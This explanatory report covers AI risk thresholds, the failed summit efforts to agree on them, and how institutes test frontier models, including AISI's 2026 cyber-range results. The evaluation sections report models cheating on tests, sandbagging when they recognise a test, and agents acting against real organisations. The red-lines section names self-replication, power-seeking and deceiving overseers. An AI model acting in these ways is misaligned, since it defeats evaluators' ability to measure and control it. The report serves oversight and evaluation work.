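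Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to shut down the city's water. Each has to break into the office network (a 20% chance of success), get from there to the pumps (1%) and avoid detection long enough to do damage (50%). If the steps are independent, an attempt succeeds 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1% of the time, and ten attempts give a yearly chance of about 1%. Under the limit, the model may add one percentage point to that yearly chance, so each attempt may succeed 0.2% of the time. If the model helps only with reaching the pumps, the chance of success at that step can rise from 1% to 2% within the limit. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to double a group's chance of reaching the pumps.

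Changing the assumptions moves the threshold, although the tolerable risk stays the same:

| Groups that try each year | Safeguards on the model | Success in reaching the pumps at which risk hits the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 2% |
| 100 | None | 1.1% |
| 10 | Stop nine groups in ten from getting help | 11%, for a group that still gets help |

The limit on how much help a model may give each criminal group depends partly on the number of groups, which has nothing to do with the model. If there are ten times as many groups, the limit is a tenth as high. The last row shows why developers usually pair a capability threshold with safeguards. An ability too dangerous to release openly may be acceptable behind access controls.

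### Does the derivation work?

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They give several reasons for starting with risk. A risk threshold concerns harm itself, while a capability may turn out to be harmless. Measuring different risks in the same unit, such as deaths or dollars, lets a company see whether it is being stricter about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder to excuse a worrying result.

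They prefer capability thresholds for everyday use because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on would-be attackers and society's weak points.

But estimates that are too unreliable to decide a release may also be too unreliable to set a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues reply that risk thresholds should inform the choice of capability threshold without determining it, alongside expert judgment and the principles of safe engineering. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lax if it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate, or if the capability brings large benefits. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it also lets a company dismiss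 an inconvenient estimate, which a limit set in advance was supposed to prevent.

Companies can also skew the risk estimate downward. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk into parts and giving each to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one assessor would estimate how much the model helps with planning, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and so on up to the release of the weapon. No single assessor would then know which answer keeps the total below the limit.

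In the water example, testers would need more than 2,000 attempts with the model and as many without it to distinguish a 1% success rate from a 2% rate by the usual statistical standards. Few developers could run that many, so they would probably replace the derived threshold with one that is easier to test but less closely tied to the original limit.

Even so, the exercise is worth doing because it records the assumptions behind each threshold. If an intelligence service later finds that a hundred groups are attacking water companies, the developer can see which threshold to tighten and by how much, which it could not do if it had chosen the threshold by intuition. Ziosi and colleagues find that capability thresholds mostly reflect whether a harm is possible and often neglect outside conditions, such as who the attackers are, which makes the matching safeguards harder to justify. Neglecting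 these conditions can also make a threshold too strict, if something other than the model already prevents the harm.

Experts have given only moderate support to basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts rated a series of statements in autumn 2024 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). This approach scored 0.54 on average, while basing capability thresholds on threat models, which describe how a harm could come about, scored 1.05. Respondents from companies were slightly against using risk thresholds this way (−0.08), and the others were in favour (0.70).

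The experts also reversed the priorities of Koessler and colleagues, giving more support to using risk thresholds directly to inform deployment decisions (1.22) than to using them to set capability thresholds (0.56). But a strict rule against deploying models over the risk threshold scored zero. The survey is not an independent check, since Schuett co-wrote both papers, and it did not cover whether thresholds are a suitable tool.

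### Limits in other industries

Many safety regulators do put a number on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues collected these examples:

| Activity | Harm or failure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
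| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

At the aviation limit, airlines that together flew 50 million hours a year would expect one such failure every 20 years. The UK nuclear limits leave a wide zone between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk. In that zone, operators have to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This principle comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics call ALARP vague and say it can make companies too cautious to innovate.

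The numbers are less scientific than their precision suggests. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators have sometimes looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, but have rarely analyzed costs and benefits systematically. Most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Many, including the UK's Health and Safety Executive, use one in a million per year as a threshold for an individual's risk of death. But for accidents that kill many people, the British and Swiss figures for acceptable risk differ by a factor of 100,000.

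Regulators cannot simply apply these numbers to AI. The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD discussed the idea of doing so with people from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI companies and the EU AI Office at an event around the Paris summit. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that some participants objected that frontier systems are too new, change too constantly and have too many uses for anyone to estimate their risks well. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people started to discuss thresholds for it. That is a good reason to start the work early, but AI misuse has a difficulty that mechanical failure lacks. An attacker who discovers a weakness in an AI system will use it again, so misuse can become more frequent after the discovery, which does not happen when someone discovers that a valve is weak.

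The limits also depend on units that AI does not have. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. A limit per calendar year would suit a software company's business cycle, but Koessler and colleagues point out that it could fail to account for a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. US nuclear regulators also define risk by distance, considering an individual's risk within one mile of a plant and the risk to society within 50 miles, but a model available online could contribute to harm anywhere.

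A limit on total risk also requires a reasonably complete list of what could go wrong. US regulators of rocket launches used to set separate risk limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. They could do this because they knew what the main dangers were. Nobody has an equivalent list for a general-purpose model, so a regulator that sets separate limits for the dangers it knows about cannot tell how much total risk it has allowed.

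Benefits are just as hard to compare. Maritime regulators studied aviation to work out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society than to the company whose model helped make it.

The structure of industrial risk limits is easier to adopt than their numerical values. The experts in the survey supported an upper limit on risk (1.25), a lower limit below which no further action is needed (0.91), and the ALARP principle for risks between the two (0.90). A developer could adopt this structure now with qualitative limits and replace them with numbers as estimates improve.

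### What became of the Seoul ministers' plan

Governments had intended to work out shared limits. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China attended the summit but did not sign. The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks.

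One example they named was the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was an AI system's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. These examples were considerably more specific than the declaration leaders had adopted the day before.

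The ministers promised less than the publicity suggested. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". In their statement, the ministers described only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit in February 2025. They did not promise to adopt the proposals or say who would write them.

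As preparatory work, the OECD then consulted the public on thresholds from July to October 2024 and surveyed experts in the autumn. *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, the programme page for the OECD's event with the UK institute, mentions the ministers' ambition among recent international initiatives. But the event ended with open questions, including how to measure each type of threshold, how to build consensus and what should happen when a model crosses one.

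The political work on thresholds stopped at about the same time. A few days before the Paris summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the summit statement dated 30 January and noted that it contained nothing about thresholds or plans to develop them. The safety paragraph in the final text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, is identical to the draft's. The UK, which had led the push for thresholds, did not sign. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that a UK spokesperson criticised the statement for lacking "practical clarity on global governance".

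A year later, the New Delhi summit produced no concrete commitments either, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). By late 2026, neither the summits nor the companies had produced a shared threshold. Ziosi and colleagues noted that companies do not even share a baseline for marginal risk.

### How existing limits are worded

Without a shared threshold, organisations have written their own, and many use an adverb to set the limit. The Seoul ministers were concerned about models that "meaningfully" assist people seeking weapons. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed that no system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted by Koessler and colleagues, called for more safeguards when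 improved capabilities would "significantly increase the risk" beyond an unacceptable level. OpenAI's 2023 framework called its limits "risk thresholds" but defined them by capability.

None of these adverbs has an agreed numerical meaning. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. One assessor could call this substantial because the chance is ten times higher, and another could call it negligible because the novice would still almost always fail. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. A developer that wants outsiders to be able to check its threshold should therefore state the starting level, the increase and the number of people who might try.

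The 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, uses a yellow line as a warning and a red line as the limit. The warning gives developers time to build safeguards before they reach the limit. With only one threshold, a developer may discover that it needs stronger security on the day it finishes training. The two-line approach works only if the yellow line is far enough below the red one that a single new model is unlikely to cross both.

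According to Ziosi and colleagues, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has recommended thresholds for a wider range of harms, including toxicity, deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm. They also cite doubts about whether such harms can be expressed in terms of risk management. Capability thresholds are poorly suited to these harms. A recruitment model can discriminate without advanced capabilities, so a useful threshold would have to measure its results, such as how often it rejects equally qualified applicants from different groups.

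### Red lines or degrees of tolerance

Some scientists and campaigners want limits that no safeguard can make acceptable to cross. Schuett and colleagues define a red line in this sense, as a capability that is unacceptable regardless of any mitigations, although they note that the term has no agreed definition. The scientists at the International Dialogues proposed five red lines, which would forbid any AI system that could:

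- replicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly approved this and taken part;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

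The Global Call for AI Red Lines renewed the demand for such limits in 2025.

Absolute limits have practical advantages. Nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe or trust a company's account of its safeguards. Safeguards can fail, and users can often remove them once a developer has published a model's weights. The limits also stay the same when competitors behave badly. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies measure only the risk they add to what rivals will release anyway, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to. The surveyed experts also supported pausing development and deployment more strongly when a model crosses a red line (1.27) than when it exceeds a capability threshold and the company lacks adequate safeguards (0.83).

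The case for graded tolerance is that many dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that helps chemists design medicines may also help a terrorist design a toxin, and banning that ability would stop both uses. Under graded tolerance, a regulator could allow the model in vetted laboratories and keep it from the public. Graded tolerance also encourages developers to keep improving their safeguards, because developers with better safeguards are allowed to do more.

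The five red lines are also less absolute than they appear. Somebody has to decide which increases in power are undue and which financial losses are serious. The self-improvement line allows a system to improve itself with human approval and assistance, so whether it crosses the line depends on its controls as well as its ability.

The two approaches can be combined, as in the ALARP system, where some risks are unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce them and the rest are a matter of degree. Red lines are most useful where a failure would be irreversible and no available safeguard is reliable. They are well suited to a system that can copy itself to outside computers and resist being shut down, but less suited to help with chemistry, because a developer can control who gets that help.

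### Who can accept a risk for everyone else?

A company that releases a model accepts a risk on behalf of everyone who might die in a pandemic started with the model's help, even if it never states how large that risk is. Most of these people will never have used the model, and they can't avoid the risk the way an airline passenger who thinks flying is too dangerous can take the train.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, but they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime. The surveyed experts opposed letting companies define thresholds alone, which scored lowest of all 98 statements (−1.43). They also opposed leaving the task to companies now and to governments eventually (−1.03), and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil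 society and affected people (1.08).

A panel would bring in more knowledge and make it harder for one interest to dominate. But nobody can vote a panel out of office, and the surveyed experts are not a sample of the people who bear the risk. Nearly half of those who gave a location lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Respondents valued input from the general public less (0.66) than input from companies (1.12), and some doubted that the public knows enough to contribute. People need technical knowledge to estimate a risk, but not to have a view on how many deaths would be too many. US nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals.

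It would probably be fairest for elected governments to set the outer limits on risk after public consultation, and for companies to convert these into capability thresholds that outsiders can check. The surveyed experts were neutral (−0.03) on a similar division of labour between governments and companies. This arrangement would demand a lot of regulators, who might have to produce their own risk estimates because companies have a reason to report low ones. A government can accept risks only for its own citizens, but a model released in California could contribute to a death in Kenya. Kenya was among the 27 countries that signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which would have given it some influence over where the limits lie.

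## Testing what a model can do

After setting a capability threshold, a developer has to find out whether its model has reached it. The main tool is an evaluation, in which testers give the model tasks and score the results. A poor evaluation can make a dangerous model look harmless, or lead a developer to restrict a model that poses little risk.

Two official guides from 2026 explain how to test what a model can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft called AI 800-2 in January and took comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released *Best Practice*, which builds on the NIST draft and is meant for evaluators outside the companies that develop models. Both guides are voluntary and concentrate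 on tests that a computer can score. They present the steps in nearly the same order, but the Network's guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is the last part of NIST's draft.

### From a purpose to a test

Suppose a developer has adopted the threshold from the water-company example, which a model reaches if it can double a criminal group's chance of getting from the office network to the pumps. The developer's evaluators first record why they are testing, which in this case is to find out whether it must restrict access to the model. France's national institute recommends also deciding who will use the result and which results would change the next step, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

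Next, the evaluators define the ability they want to measure, which the Network calls the measurement construct. "The ability to get from an office network to the pump controls without human help" is narrow enough to test, while "hacking ability" would be too vague. The narrower definition also clearly excludes breaking into the office network. But it differs from the threshold, which concerned help to a group of people. A model that fails on its own might still greatly help a criminal who takes over whenever it gets stuck.

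A test has construct validity if it measures what its evaluators intend to measure. A multiple-choice exam on industrial equipment would mainly measure recall, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model could attack that equipment. AISI had a subtler problem in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to get through first. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

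A test result has external validity if it also holds outside the test. A model might break in and reach a company's pumps in a simulation that nobody is monitoring, but fail at a real company whose staff notice the intrusion.

Once evaluators have settled on a construct, they look for an existing test that fits it, which they should check for two common defects. A test is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. If three models score 97%, 98% and 98%, an evaluator cannot tell whether one is far more capable than the others. A test is contaminated when a model has trained on its questions or on very similar material. If the training data included a web page with the solution to a hacking puzzle, the model may solve that puzzle from memory but fail a new one of the same difficulty.

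Evaluators can reduce contamination by keeping questions or answers private. NIST launched a programme in 2026 that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But when questions are private, outsiders cannot easily repeat the test or find mistakes in the answer key.

A model's score is also hard to interpret without a point of comparison. On AISI's question sets, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. A model that scored 45% on both would be below the experts in chemistry but above them in biology.

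### Getting a model's best performance

The evaluators then write a protocol, which sets out the tasks, the instructions to the model, the settings and the scoring. The Network recommends scoring every model by the same criteria but allows the instructions to differ. A prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another, and the difference in their scores would then be partly due to the prompt.

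Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform at the level an evaluation is meant to measure, which for a dangerous ability is usually the best the model can do. Evaluators rewrite instructions, give the model better tools, let it reason for longer and raise its token limit. They also need to switch off its safeguards when testing underlying ability, since a refusal would look like an inability, but keep them on when testing the public product.

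All this adjustment can inflate a score. If evaluators try 50 prompts and report the best, some of its success will be luck on those particular tasks. The Network therefore recommends dividing the tasks into separate groups:

- two to five tasks for exploring how the model behaves;
- 70–80% of the tasks for tuning the prompts and settings;
- 20–30% for the final score, which the evaluators do not look at until the tuning is finished.

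With 100 tasks, that could mean groups of 4, 72 and 24. The split protects against luck in tuning but leaves only 24 tasks for the final score. If the model solved 12 of them, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 71%. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and evaluators with a large collection of tasks can reserve a larger share for the final score.

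The protocol must also state how many attempts the model gets at each task. A model that solves a task in 30% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). The 30% figure is more useful to a company that wants dependable software, and the 83% figure is more useful to an assessor who expects criminals to keep trying.

### Running, debugging and reporting

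Evaluators should begin with small runs to catch errors before spending the whole budget. They keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and record its version, the provider that served it and every setting. They also have to contain the model. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organisations.

Evaluators keep debugging throughout the runs, and much of this work is reading transcripts. A model may have failed because it misunderstood the instructions or put a correct answer in the wrong format. It may also have passed by cheating, for instance by finding a solution file that a tester left behind. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators can use another language model to search thousands of transcripts for cheating, but the Network advises them to check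 a sample of that model's judgments against human judgments. The same advice applies when a language model grades the answers.

A test report should give the uncertainty of each result and enough detail for others to judge the method. Researchers at Princeton University, in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), welcomed the draft's practices on sharing data and qualifying claims, but argued that it gives too little attention to reliability. If two models each solve 70% of tasks, but one always fails the same 30% while the other fails unpredictably, users can work around only the first model's weaknesses. In more than 500 test runs on 14 models, the researchers found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had barely improved.

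Reliability matters more to people who depend on a model than to criminals misusing it, who can repeat an attempt until it succeeds if their failures go unnoticed. Assessors of dangerous abilities should therefore consider how much a failure would set back an attacker before they treat a low average score as reassuring.

### What each kind of test can show

The Network's guide deals mainly with automated questions, and institutes use several other kinds of test alongside them.

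| Kind of test | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated questions | A computer scores hundreds of answers | Knowledge and some reasoning, cheaply and consistently | Whether the model can carry out a long task or help a person do so |
| Agent tasks | The model uses tools to complete a defined job, such as exploiting a flaw in a program | Practical skill on separate parts of a problem | Whether it can combine those skills in a long operation |
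| Simulated networks | The model attacks a mock organisation from start to finish | Planning and persistence over many steps | Success against real defenders, unless the simulation includes them |
| Expert probing | Specialists question the model and follow up on its answers | Subtle errors, and abilities that no fixed test covers | A precise rate, or a result that another expert is sure to reproduce |
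| Human uplift studies | People attempt a task with the model, and others attempt it with ordinary tools | How much the model helps people in that setting | What happens with other users, newer models or years of preparation |

More realistic tests tend to cost more. Automated questions work well for screening models, but the Network warns that automation leads evaluators to favor abilities that a machine can score easily. Written answers also reveal little about manual skill, so AISI had novices attempt laboratory tasks with a model's help, as Transformer reports in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

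For the water company, a sensible sequence of tests would start with agent tasks on industrial equipment, move to a simulated network if the model did well, and end with a study comparing moderately skilled people working with and without the model. Only the study would measure the kind of help the threshold covers.

### AISI's cyber tests in 2026

AISI has published the most detailed series of government test results, and they show how the choice of test affects the findings. Since 2023 it has moved from questioning chatbots to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text, and then to cyber ranges. AISI uses "range" to mean a simulated network in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself.

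The best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a small corporate network. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute gave each model up to 100 million tokens per run. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps per run, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

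AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range that the earlier checkpoint had failed to finish. Cooling Tower has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced results from a harder cyber range called Zero Energy. Its designers gave the network stronger security and planted no route for an attacker to find, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A model had to recover an encoded administrator password from the research part of the network. A typical successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber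 range* (2026). The slightly older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

| Range | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
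| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

AISI also tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

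Other estimates show a similar trend. AISI calculates from the data of METR, a non-profit research group, that time horizons for general software work have doubled every 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 for offensive cyber tasks. These groups use similar methods, so they could share the same mistakes. But AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

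Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's trend, but the tests could not measure the difference well. The collection contains only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

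### What ten runs can show

Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the exact method gives an interval from about 7% to about 65%. The upper end is the true rate at which 3 or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which 3 or more would occur 2.5% of the time.

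| Result | Success rate in the test | True rates compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | Up to 26% (one-sided 95% bound) |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the model's chance of success is the same in each.

The intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap widely. An assessor can use Fisher's exact test to compare the two versions of Mythos Preview directly. If both were equally capable, chance alone would divide their 9 successes in 20 runs at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant only if this probability is below 5%. AISI would need a little over 40 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%.

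The newer version may well be better, especially since it also completed the second range. But an assessor can't conclude from The Last Ones alone that it is twice as capable. Even a real doubling of the completion rate could come from a small improvement in the success rate at each step. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of steps would finish 30% of its runs, and one that succeeded at 98.4% would finish 60%. The average number of steps completed is a useful second measure because it includes progress made in failed runs.

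If a model completes an attack once, and evaluators have read the transcript and ruled out cheating, they know that it can complete that attack under those conditions. Failure is much harder to interpret. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail every run in about one of every 20 ten-run tests. Even a 10% success rate would give an attacker an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts.

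To rule out a success rate above 5% with the same confidence, evaluators would need 59 runs, all of them failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 59 runs at that price would cost about $10,000. A national institute could afford that for a decision about releasing a frontier model, although its staff would also have to check the transcripts. The Zero Energy result is uncertain in the same way, but for high success rates. Five successes in five runs would be compatible with a true rate as low as 55%, and ten in ten with a rate as low as 74%.

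### How a test can understate ability

Weak elicitation is the most common reason for a score that is too low. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with a larger budget might have done better. The limit on the time-horizon tasks is forty times lower. AISI chose this limit to keep results comparable between years, and says that it understates what the models can do. Such a limit is reasonable for measuring a trend but would be a mistake when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. However, AISI later found that raising the limits on computation also changed how fast the frontier appeared to move.

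Autonomous tests also leave out the help a criminal would probably give a model that got stuck. According to Help Net Security, AISI did not measure how much the models on Zero Energy could assist a human attacker, and it noted that a person steering the model might improve the results.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. It might refuse a dangerous task that it would perform for a real user, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Clues that reveal a test are hard to remove. When AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it. The Network asks evaluators to report any case in which a model mentions being tested, but warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. More runs would not solve this problem, because if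 a model holds back every time, repeated failures make a misleading result look more certain.

### How a test can overstate danger

The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports a further argument from sceptics: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast. It is weaker evidence about the model's ability, because testers often switch off safeguards that apply to the public and attackers need time to adopt new tools.

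Zero Energy answered part of the objection. It had software that detects attacks on individual computers, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design. But it still had no security team to respond to an alarm. Help Net Security lists other conditions that favoured the models:

- AISI had disabled their safeguards;
- a Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation;
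- the network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations;
- a faulty router setting let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The router fault matters most because it removed part of the attack that AISI had meant to test. However, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He also said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

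An assessor may therefore conclude that, by late 2026, the best models could carry out long attacks and break into a fairly well-protected but not actively defended network, all without human help. The assessor can't use AISI's success rates in a risk model as the chance of a successful attack on a real company. For the water company, Cooling Tower gives good reason to think that a model could help an intruder who is already inside, but it doesn't show whether that help would raise the chance of reaching real pumps from 1% to 2%.

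These conclusions also go out of date quickly. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the most capable closed models on cyber tasks. An ability that a developer keeps behind safeguards may therefore be available without them less than a year later.

### What the institutes agree on

In December 2025, members of the Network met researchers and companies in San Diego and reached a preliminary consensus, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). They agreed that evaluators should state their objectives in advance, match the elicitation to them, check the quality of their results and report uncertainty. Reports should describe each evaluation separately, allow others to repeat it in principle, and present the main findings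 in terms policymakers can understand. Evaluators should also consider other languages and cultures.

The disagreements were closer to the decisions that evaluations are meant to support. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists five open questions:

- whether evaluations should use risk models;
- what evaluators should put first when money and staff are short;
- which details they should publish and which they should keep secret;
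- how flexible report templates should be;
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, and not only the model inside it.

When a test is meant to show whether an AI model has crossed a threshold, evaluators need a risk model to know which ability to measure and how much of it is too much. Some participants doubted the need for risk models because many evaluations, such as those on public benchmarks, are not meant to measure risk. That is a good reason not to require a risk model for every test.

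By July 2026, three members had published proposals on some of the other questions. According to AISI, Canada's institute favoured being as open as possible about purposes and methods, but would withhold dangerous test data and ways around safeguards. France's institute advised starting with tests that need few resources and going further only when they show a signal. Singapore's institute recommended testing whole systems in realistic settings and judging both the result and how the system reached it. The Network has not adopted these proposals as common rules.

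Members have also tested models together. In a joint exercise in July 2025, they worked on methods for testing agents in cases of leaked information, fraud and cyberattack, according to AISI. A year later, the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found it behind the leading closed American models in cyber capability. But joint exercises have not yet produced a common method for testing agents. The Network's guide does not cover agent tests, safeguard tests or human uplift studies. For agents, it refers evaluators to NIST's draft and a protocol from METR. The Network's members plan to give agents particular attention in their next round of guidance.

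## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

After testing, assessors have to work out what harm a model's abilities could lead to. They follow the same steps a developer uses to set a capability threshold, but in reverse, since the developer starts with a tolerable level of harm and works back to an ability.

A test score alone is little help in estimating that harm. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 hard questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help. Novices who used models scored 28%, better than the experts but only about half as well as the models alone, perhaps because they asked the wrong questions, did not recognise the right answers or had older models. The test also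 doesn't show whether any of them could have carried out an experiment, or whether anyone with bad intentions would try.

### What a risk model adds

To build a risk model for deliberate misuse, assessors estimate:

- how many people or groups would try to cause the harm, and how often;
- which steps an attempt involves, and the chance of success at each;
- how much harm a successful attempt would do;
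- how much of the added danger the safeguards would prevent.

They do this once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with it. The difference is the risk the model adds.

Capability tests mainly provide evidence about the chance of success at particular steps of an attack. Assessors must estimate the rest from other sources, such as crime statistics, intelligence on would-be attackers and the history of past attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are extremely rare, partly because the people who want to commit them seldom have the expertise and resources. A model that gave skill to people with the motive could therefore raise the risk a great deal, though even a large increase in skill would add little risk if hardly anyone had the motive.

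### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first systematic attempts to quantify every part of the chain. The project, led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, covered nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and infrastructure disruption.

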